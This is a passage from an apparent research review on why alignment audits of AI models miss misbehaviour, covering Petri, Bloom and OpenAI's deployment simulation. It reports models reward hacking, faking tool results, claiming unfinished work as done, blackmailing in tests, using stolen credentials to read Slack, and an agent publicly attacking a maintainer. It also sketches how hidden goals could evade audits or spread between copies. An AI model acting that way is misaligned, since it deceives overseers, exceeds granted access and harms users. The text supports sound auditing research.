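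Seed instructions produce more variety for the same effort. In Petri, an auditor model reads a seed of about a paragraph, invents a user, and writes the system prompt. It then plays the user and simulates the tools while talking to the model under test. If one approach fails, the auditor can go back and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript. The AI company Anthropic released Petri in 2025 and later handed it to the non-profit Meridian Labs. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current library has over 170 seeds, and conversations are limited to 30 turns by default. Each seed can produce many different conversations, but they all share its premise.

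Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how the company writes seeds. Researchers list situations, drawing on real incidents, other research and talks with colleagues. They draft seeds, drop those that seem redundant or uninformative, and try the rest on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because older models misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to find seeds that work, but it favours situations in which earlier models misbehaved, and a new model with a new objective may misbehave in different ones. The average score also depends on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour, a number Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". The scores are therefore useful for comparing models but don't estimate prevalence.

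Bloom, a related tool, starts from a behaviour instead of a situation. A researcher describes the behaviour, and an AI model works out how it might appear, invents scenarios to bring it out, and plays the user and the tools. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) found in *Bloom* that the choice of model affects what the frame contains. When different models wrote questions about politics, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. The results also depend on which model acts out the scenarios. One test model had a planted habit of becoming more cheerful as a conversation went on. On a ten-point scale, it scored about 1 point above a normal model when GPT-5 was the auditor, and about 6 points above with other auditors.

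The current version of Bloom, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, turns a description of a behaviour into seeds and scoring criteria, and Petri runs them. Because Bloom needs the description first, auditors can't use it to look for a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

### What the corpora miss

Most invented cases are short. Petri stops at 30 turns by default, and the longest of the four benchmarks that Gupta and colleagues published with Bloom runs for 15. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps in one session. Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a problem that the company's early tests largely missed. Before release, the model had seemed to handle users with delusions well, mainly because it contradicted them early in the conversation. A larger investigation after release found that it became more affirming when a simulated user kept insisting.

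Audit corpora also leave out live systems. In Petri and Bloom, a model makes up the results of the tested model's actions, so a password never opens a real account. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that Bloom can't capture behaviour that depends on actual consequences. Dish, an add-on to Petri, puts the tested model into the software that real users run, such as Claude Code, with its real system prompt and tools. But the auditor still writes the results of almost all tool calls, according to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*. This keeps the tests safe, but a simulated server has only the weaknesses the auditor thinks of, while a capable agent on a real server may find others.

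Some of the most consequential uses of AI models are private. Anthropic's sabotage report concentrates on use within Anthropic and major governments, where the company expects Opus 4 to have the most powerful means available to it. Outside auditors rarely have logs from such places and must guess what the work looks like. Lynch and colleagues filled their fictional lab with chat messages, project history and code, but a real lab would differ in ways they couldn't know. Williams and colleagues' sample of real ChatGPT conversations also leaves out these private uses.

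It is also hard to tell which users the invented cases represent. Vishwarupe and colleagues list the user population among the things that shape a deployed system's behaviour, but none of the eight features they rated concerns language. When a seed doesn't specify the user's language, age or country, the auditor model fills in these details, probably with the kinds of people most common in its training data. The political slant of some of Bloom's questions shows that such a bias can arise unintentionally. If a model behaved well in English and badly in Hausa, a corpus of English conversations would not reveal the problem.

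Anthropic added collusion between agents to Petri's seed instructions only in January 2026. In these scenarios, the auditor model writes the other agents' messages. In real use, the other agents may be copies of the tested model with the same hidden objective, and the auditor can't write their messages convincingly without information about that objective.

Finally, some uses don't exist yet when auditors write their cases. Lynch and colleagues describe an incident involving OpenClaw, software that gives an AI agent broad permissions and tools for personal use. An OpenClaw agent submitted a change to the programming library matplotlib, and when a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. An auditor could have written this scenario in advance only by imagining an agent with its own account, a place to publish and a grievance. Each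 new generation of models makes new uses practical, and seeds refined on older models are unlikely to include them.

### Misbehaviour that depends on the situation

Several experiments show that a model's behaviour can differ greatly between situations that an audit might include and ones that it might leave out.

One case is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high score in training, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that had learned about such tricks from documents or from their prompts. They then trained these models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training programme, where the tricks worked. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated tests.

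The researchers next gave the models standard safety training on chat-like prompts. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), misbehaviour then fell to zero in chat-like tests, but in agentic tests, where the model acts on its own with tools, it remained at up to 70 percent of its earlier level. These models would have passed an audit made up only of chats. A different remedy, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent. Anthropic has begun to use this remedy in training Claude.

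In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, using publicly available models. They trained the models on programming problems with three built-in loopholes, then gave them a set of misalignment tests. One version of the small model Olmo 7B gave misaligned answers to 2.5 percent of a set of open questions, but misbehaved in 65 percent of runs of a test called Frame Colleague. A second version misbehaved in 18 percent of Frame Colleague runs and 1 percent of runs of a test called Monitor Disruption. GPT-OSS 20B misbehaved in 4 percent and 18 percent of runs of the same two tests, so whether it or the second Olmo version looks worse depends on which test an auditor includes.

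Golechha and colleagues did not find consistently high misalignment across models and tests. Olmo 7B also became somewhat more misaligned in a control run without loopholes, so reward hacking may not explain all of its bad behaviour. The uneven rates are a problem for an auditor whatever their cause.

Dubiński and colleagues found large differences even between questions that look almost the same. They tested three remedies for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful or hateful answers on other subjects. The remedies were mixing good examples into the training data, training on good examples afterwards, and adding a prompt that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. They asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each, with and without a cue that resembled the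 bad training data.

| Training | Cue | Bad answers without the cue | Bad answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with poison | The user is bored on a fishing trip, not a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | The answer must be a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | The same | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
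| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | The same | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | The question is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The first row is the result for one question, and the other rows are averages over all eight. With the cue present, the bad answers extended beyond food and code.

A random sample could easily miss the fish-recipe model's problem. If one question in 200 was about the sea (an invented share), and the model answered 5 percent of those badly, the overall rate of bad answers would be 0.025 percent. By the rule of three, auditors would need about 12,000 random questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad answer.

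The cues can also be hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give answers that matched Hitler's biography, always under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the training instruction. Some also did so under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which a cautious developer might well write.

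These were small training runs on purpose-built data, and some effects were weak. GPT-4o trained on the teaching examples gave bad answers only 0.3 percent of the time, even with the cue. Adding written reasoning to the training data also reduced the rate of bad answers, in one experiment from 18.4 to 3.1 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. The bad answers do show that ordinary training can leave a model with a broad tendency to misbehave that standard questions don't bring out, although bad answers to odd questions don't prove that a model has a goal.

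### The model and the system around it

Vishwarupe and colleagues make a more general argument that tests of a model alone can't establish how it will behave in use. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around it (prompt, memory, search, interface and tools), and C is the context, including the users, the task and the oversight. Tests of M can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference. For example, two clinics might use the same model to advise on drug interactions. The first passes each question straight to the model, which answers at once. The second has the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The weights are identical, so no test of the weights could distinguish the two systems.

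One study tested how much scaffolding matters by collecting 180 transcripts from three models in four set-ups, ranging from a plain chatbot to one with instructions to help users verify its answers. Coders scored how much the model helped users do this, from 0 to 2. The verification instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 in every set-up. Auditors therefore can't test a model in one set-up and apply a standard correction for the others. But the study measured a kind of helpfulness, so it is only indirect evidence about misbehaviour.

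One objection is that only tests of the model itself are cheap and comparable enough to use across companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that evaluators could agree on a few fixed configurations and test every model in each. They also propose that auditors state which configurations their evidence applies to, which amounts to publishing the sampling frame.

The formula shows that test results for the model don't determine its behaviour in use, but they could still predict it well if S and C made little difference. A hidden objective is also a property of M, so auditors might detect it in a set-up unlike the one where it would do harm, but only if the test set-up gives the model an opportunity to act on the objective.

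### Misalignment that begins after release

Even a perfect sample of future situations could miss a misaligned goal if the model doesn't have the goal yet. A model with largely benign aims might adopt a dangerous one in a rare situation, such as an unusually ambitious task with real resources. If the goal is long-term, the model has a reason to pass it on to other copies of itself, because success is more likely if more copies work towards it. It could leave instructions in shared code or memory files, alter other copies' system prompts, or post text online that they later read. The goal could also spread unintentionally if other copies continue a pattern they find in their context. xAI's chatbot Grok provided a crude example. It called itself MechaHitler on X for a time, and the trait may have spread through posts it read there.

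Such a model wouldn't need to deceive its auditors, because it would have nothing to hide during the audit. The goal could also become widespread even if it rarely arose spontaneously. Suppose it arises spontaneously in one session in 10 million, and each affected session passes it to R others on average. If R is 0.5, the spread dies out, and the total number of cases is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 times the number that arose spontaneously. If R is 2, a single case leads to over a million new ones in the twentieth round. A clean audit can bound the spontaneous rate but not R. Surveys of animal disease have a similar limit, since a herd that is free of infection on the day of the survey may become infected a week later.

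Auditors could still test part of this process by writing cases in which a company's shared memory already contains traces of a misaligned copy, and seeing how often the model continues in the same way. They would have to write these cases because they can't sample the memory's future contents. The results would give some idea of R, at least for the kinds of traces the auditors think of.

Deliberate spread would also require planning and stealth. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed Opus 4's weakness at complex tasks and at covering its tracks among its main reasons for reassurance, but it expected to need much stronger assessments and safeguards for near-future models.

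### Do tendencies carry over?

Both arguments are weaker if a model's tendencies carry over from one situation to another. Anthropic relied partly on this assumption in its 2025 report. It considered gaps in its tests likely to be "a live issue", but expected the tests to have caught any broad pattern of dangerous goals. Its methods had found the misbehaviour that researchers planted in two exercises, and earlier models had behaved after release much as they had in testing. Anthropic noted that the tests could still miss a model that has dangerous goals but doesn't believe it has yet been in a situation where acting on them makes sense. It thought this would require implausibly strong awareness and reasoning from its models at the time.

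The best evidence that good behaviour can carry over from chats to agentic tasks comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests, which the researchers attribute largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on more chats, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Its average rate of misbehaviour in three agentic tests fell from 22 percent to about zero, although the model never had to act itself in the training data.

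In the same research, training on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the tests reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 percent. Better-reasoned example answers brought it down to about 3 percent, but training on such scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Such training lowers the rate inside the sampling frame but leaves it largely unchanged outside, so the coverage bias grows as test results improve.

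Safe behaviour may also be harder to carry over to new tasks than skill. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate a teacher that does the same tasks but ignores safety. Both kinds of teacher were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks, partly because what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. A model may therefore be able to do a new task before it can do it safely.

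These results make it unlikely that a varied audit would miss a model that pursues a dangerous goal nearly everywhere. They give much less assurance about a goal tied to a particular subject, tool or phrase, and auditors can't tell from a clean result which kind of model they have. Auditors can check for some of these dependencies by changing one feature of a situation at a time. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a design for money transfers, in which a model receives identical prompts and rules with and without working tools.

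Changing one feature at a time works only if auditors know which features to change. Dubiński and colleagues think that people who haven't seen the bad training data are unlikely to guess its cues, and that searching all possible cues may be impractical. They suggest broader tests and tools that use the structure of the training data to find unintended behaviour. A company could search its data for unusual formats and subjects and write test cases around them, but outside auditors could do this only if the company shared the data.

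## Does sampling real conversations solve the problem?

Auditors who can't guess which situations will trigger a misbehaviour can sample situations from real use. Few people would think to test a model on recipes for a fishing trip, but some users of a large chat service have probably asked for them. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues published in June 2026, draws its test situations from past conversations. This removes much of the guesswork, but it limits the sampling frame to situations that people have already brought to an older model.

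### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose people are currently using GPT-5.2, and OpenAI wants to know how often GPT-5.4 will misbehave. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. This kept part, called the prefix, may include several earlier replies by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.

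Next, an automated auditing system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add anything it finds to their list, finalise the instructions for each item's grader, and use the rate at which it flags replies as the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

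Fixing the graders in advance prevents the researchers from adjusting them until forecast and outcome agree. But a grader that misses half of all lies will miss about half in both the forecast and the outcome, so the two can match even though both rates are far too low. Comparing them after release therefore tests the sampling and the replay, but provides little evidence that the graders are accurate.

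Williams and colleagues argue that, with this method, coverage becomes largely a problem of sample size and detection. A random sample of real use contains every kind of situation roughly in proportion to how often it arises, so even unusual situations will appear if the sample is large enough. The auditors then only have to recognise the misbehaviour. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), adds that the company can improve coverage by using more computing power, where other tests would require people to write more cases. OpenAI does not expect the method, as used so far, to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

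The argument holds only for situations inside the sampling frame, and Williams and colleagues advise readers to treat their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. It also assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones and that the replay gives the model the same conditions as the real product.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are misaligned actions, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, and made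 the forecasts for the other models retrospectively.

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, and they cover nine of the content categories. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 percent), and the Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54 percent). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were ties, because no model failed any of the extremism prompts and so the scores predicted no change.

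For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the Challenging Prompts nine times. A company can't know before a release which changes will be large, so the results for all 27 cases are a better guide to what it can expect. The simulation was right in 20 of them and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some categories are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 produced extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies and fabricated facts in 322, and even a crude forecast would put those two in the right order. The published GPT-5.4 figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, and about 0.87 for assuming that every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level.

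The formal test also found no significant advantage over assuming unchanged rates. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies and K is the number the grader flagged. A lower score is better. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p-value 0.66). A few frequent or badly predicted categories largely determine this average. Without the worst-predicted one, calculator hacking, the two methods would have had nearly the same average. The following table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

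| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which is the kind of warning a company needs before a release. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, its forecast was closer than an assumption of no change, but this was true in only three of the other nine. Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, so the simulation made GPT-5.4 look safer in those categories than it turned out to be.

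The history of the forecasts also weakens the evidence somewhat. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. On 20 April, after the release but before they had seen the outcomes, they replaced it with forecasts from an improved simulation. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in their comparison figures, and correcting these made the simulation look worse. Its advantage over the Challenging Prompts in predicting rates had a p-value of 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say the last figure should not count as confirmation.

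### Finding calculator hacking, then misjudging it

Calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a web search. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. The automated audit found calculator hacking when they used GPT-5.1 to replay older conversations, so the method could have alerted OpenAI before the release.

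One strength of replaying conversations is that it revealed calculator hacking without anyone having to write a scenario about arithmetic and browsers. Reading the old logs would not have revealed the habit, because it was new with GPT-5.1. However, the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran this audit, and it was fairly common. One success in one attempt also leaves the audit's sensitivity very uncertain. Even an audit that could find only one in twenty new misbehaviours would succeed on a single trial 5 percent of the time. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence.

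The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. The simulation predicted a calculator hacking rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled.

### Changed conversations or an unfaithful replay?

To find out where such errors came from, the researchers ran a third simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations that people had started with GPT-5.4 itself. Let r(5.4→5.2) be GPT-5.4's rate of misbehaviour when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) its rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) its rate in real use. The error of a forecast is then the product of two ratios:

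r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio on the right compares two replays that differ only in their prefixes, so it measures the effect of changed conversations. The second compares a replay with real use of the same model, so it measures how much the replay environment differs from the real product. In survey terms, the first is closest to coverage error and the second to measurement error, although Williams and colleagues don't use these labels.

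The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than about a factor of 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers had generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, and they suspect this was the main cause. They have since corrected it. Calculator hacking involves the browser tool, which probably makes it especially sensitive to such differences.

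OpenAI considers this good news, because it is easier for engineers to make a replay more faithful than to predict what users will ask next. That seems right for these releases, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released about three months apart, so their users had little reason to change what they asked. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden jump in what models can do. A company also can't calculate the first ratio before a release, because the new model's conversations don't exist yet.

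Rates of misbehaviour also drift while a model is in use. In the typical category, weekly rates varied more during a single model's time in service than they did from one model to the next, though the largest differences were between models. OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain some of the drift. The researchers had sampled from a long period to get a wide range of conversations, but now think the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts.

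### What the frame still excludes

Williams and colleagues exclude temporary chats, API and Codex traffic, and some other kinds of use, which together are unlikely to be a random sample of all use. People may choose a temporary chat for subjects they would rather not keep on record. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, and Dubiński and colleagues found that an unusual instruction can bring out misbehaviour that standard questions miss. In Codex, the model can change files and run programs, so it has more ways to do harm than in a chat.

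A model with a hidden objective concerning company secrets, for example, might have few opportunities to act on it in the remaining conversations and many in the excluded ones. OpenAI could extend the frame to some of these products, as it has done for its own employees' coding work, but customers' privacy limits how much it can add.

The simulated model also writes only one reply per conversation. If a model steers its users gradually over ten messages, a replay may include only its tenth, after another model wrote the first nine. Claude Opus 4, for instance, became more affirming towards users with delusions as they kept insisting. In a replay, its predecessor would have written the earlier replies to such users, perhaps quite differently.

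In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This is reassuring for the tracked categories, most of which, such as hate or an invented search result, are visible in a single reply. It is less reassuring for a goal that a model pursues over many turns through replies that each look harmless. The graders labelled only the last reply in each conversation, so they would probably have missed such a pattern in real conversations too.

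### Replaying work with tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, and many of them read or change something outside the conversation, such as a file or a server. By the time researchers replay the session, those things have changed. Researchers also can't run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might leak data or cause damage during the test.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4 in Codex, and replayed them with GPT-5.5, which the company had not yet released. The simulating model had four aids:

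- the original session, so that it could answer an identical tool call with the identical result and reproduce temporary failures, which often lead models to misbehave;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

To test how realistic the result was, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. With all four, it picked the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed the sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to the real ones.

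This is a large improvement, but it has limits. The model under test might be able to tell the two apart even though the judge couldn't. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. The original session is also a less useful guide when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, and a new kind of misbehaviour will often begin that way. For instance, if the new model opens a connection that no earlier agent tried, the simulating model has to invent what is on the other end.

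Other companies have had the same problem. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before deploying them. Tools that would read or change real accounts instead return made-up responses in the correct format. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration, but most of the engineering work went into keeping the simulation consistent with the real system. Nubank uses the results to decide what to improve, but relies on live tests to decide what to release.

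### Later releases and criticism

No outside group appears to have replicated the forecasts. Doing so would require access to a company's private conversations and its unreleased model, so most of the further evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports on later models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes using the method for GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model. Replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave rates that were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones for disallowed content, and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The replay had apparently become more faithful. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, so the last step of the method, the comparison with real use, failed for that release. Improving the simulation and keeping its forecasts comparable are both necessary,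 but improvements make earlier forecasts harder to check.

The company forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and that harmful replies about mental health would fall by about 40 percent. It used a 10 percent significance level and did not correct for testing many categories at once. With 20 categories and no real changes, this method could flag two by chance.

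The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in coding work inside OpenAI, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored real internal use. This is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol that employees were already using, so the prediction wasn't purely a forecast. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated continuations passed for real 42 percent of the time, less often than in the first study.

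OpenAI has not used deployment simulation for every update. *GPT-5.6* (2026), on the August versions of the models in ChatGPT, includes none and relies on challenging prompts and on simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. With these users, the share of acceptable replies about self-harm fell from 96.7 percent for the previous model to 90.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. Either the simulated users behaved in ways that real ones rarely do, or the trial missed a rare problem. Replaying real conversations might have helped show which.

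In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. Graders flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of the 34, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Astra searched for credentials more often than its predecessor, although most other kinds of misbehaviour became rarer.

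A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, contrasts this result with one of OpenAI's purpose-built tests. The test gave the models very difficult hacking exercises in which researchers had planted an easier but forbidden way to get the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none, whereas serious misbehaviour only halved in the simulation of real work. The post attributes this difference to OpenAI's training, which it says removed the particular failures that had attracted attention but left the underlying misalignment in place.

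The difference between the two results is real, and publishing only the first would have given too favourable a picture. But the difference doesn't establish the post's explanation. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target the hacking test. If false alarms by the graders affected both models equally, they could also make the improvement in the simulation look smaller. The graders flagged milder misbehaviour in 13.6 percent of Astra's tasks and 19.5 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, though the post claims it was almost equally common in the two models.

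### Public conversations for outside auditors

Auditors outside AI companies can't sample private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their anonymised chats published. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of these conversations at random, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, and compared how often the models misbehaved in these replies with how often they did in real use.

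Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in a given category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, and it suggests that much of what makes a chat model misbehave is common to many ordinary requests and changes slowly.

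Outside auditors usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When researchers hid this reasoning from the graders in one study, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study that included two more models, found that the effect depends on the category. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because graders have trouble noticing that an answer leaves out uncertainty when they can't see the reasoning that expressed it.

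WildChat is much less useful for studying how agents behave. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two messages from the user, and 3 percent consist of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll picked out the six categories that seemed most connected to tool use and long tasks, and found that errors in these were about 37 times as large as in the others. The six include lying about tools, fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. Most of these are forms of deception, which is the behaviour an auditor looking for a hidden objective most needs data on.

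GPT-5.1's calculator hacking was an encouraging exception. It appeared in replies to WildChat conversations about as often as in real use, even though those conversations took place long before the behavior existed. An outside auditor could therefore have found it using WildChat.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They gave each model 10,000 conversations to continue and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without telling it what to look for. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published ranking based on Petri, the auditing agent that invents high-stakes scenarios. For those eleven, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

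This agreement is surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short everyday requests, while Petri's scenarios concern matters such as deception and resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is correct. Everyday replies may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, which are far more common than the serious misbehaviour its scenarios are meant to provoke.

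If the first explanation is right, auditors can learn something about dangerous behaviour from inexpensive tests on everyday conversations. If the second is right, a polished model with a secret goal could rank near the top of both lists. The agreement between the lists doesn't show which explanation is right, and part of it may reflect progress over time, since newer models tended to do better on both measures. The judge, an OpenAI model, may also have been lenient towards other OpenAI models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

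Auditors could learn more from individual scenarios than from overall scores. For instance, they could check whether WildChat also predicts how often models sabotage oversight in Petri. For agents, they would first need a public collection of long sessions in which agents use tools. Sheahan and Carroll propose that AI companies support such collections, with users' consent, and check them against their own private data. Without that check, an outside auditor could not tell whether the public sessions resemble real ones.

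## How does the choice of cases distort the result?

Auditors with a large pool of real conversations still have to choose which ones to test, and some of the chosen cases never produce a usable result. Both the choice of cases and the missing results can introduce selection error, even if the sampling frame includes every relevant situation.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Statisticians call a sample purposive when researchers pick the cases for a reason, and representative when the cases reflect the population. Most alignment audits use purposive samples because auditors want situations that might bring out misbehaviour. Some samples are also adversarial, meaning auditors search for cases that make the model fail or reuse cases that made earlier models fail.

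A failure rate on hard cases is a poor guide to prevalence, because the relation between the two differs between misbehaviours. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9 percent of OpenAI's adversarially chosen prompts about violence and 5.7 percent of those about hate, but Williams and colleagues found that hateful replies were nearly three times as common as violent ones in real use.

The choice of scenario can matter more than the choice of model. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection and cut each one partway through. An auditor model then continued the session, playing the user and the tools, while the model under test did the work. The audits tested for overeagerness, which means going beyond what the user authorised in order to achieve the user's goal, so it is not a hidden objective. In one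 scenario, the model's login fails and a colleague's valid credentials are in a nearby file. In another, the file it needs to edit is read-only. In the third, the user only asks questions, and the audit checks whether the model changes something anyway.

Across three models and three scenarios, the overeager behaviour appeared in 1 to 94 percent of runs. In the scenario with the colleague's credentials, it appeared in 1 to 6 percent. Each model was the worst in one scenario: DeepSeek V4 Pro with the credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra with the locked file and Kimi K3 with the questions. An auditor who used only one scenario could therefore have made any of them look worst.

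Lim and Neo started from real sessions but selected them heavily. They used only sessions with English prompts in which an agent had written all the code, and excluded those that other researchers had labelled as misaligned. They spread the 100 sessions across projects because a random draw would have taken about 30 from a single project. A language model then chose the point in each session that best suited the scenario. These choices are sensible for comparing models, but the 94 percent is a rate for situations set up to test one behaviour, and the rate in ordinary coding sessions could be far lower.

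### When a skewed sample is the right one

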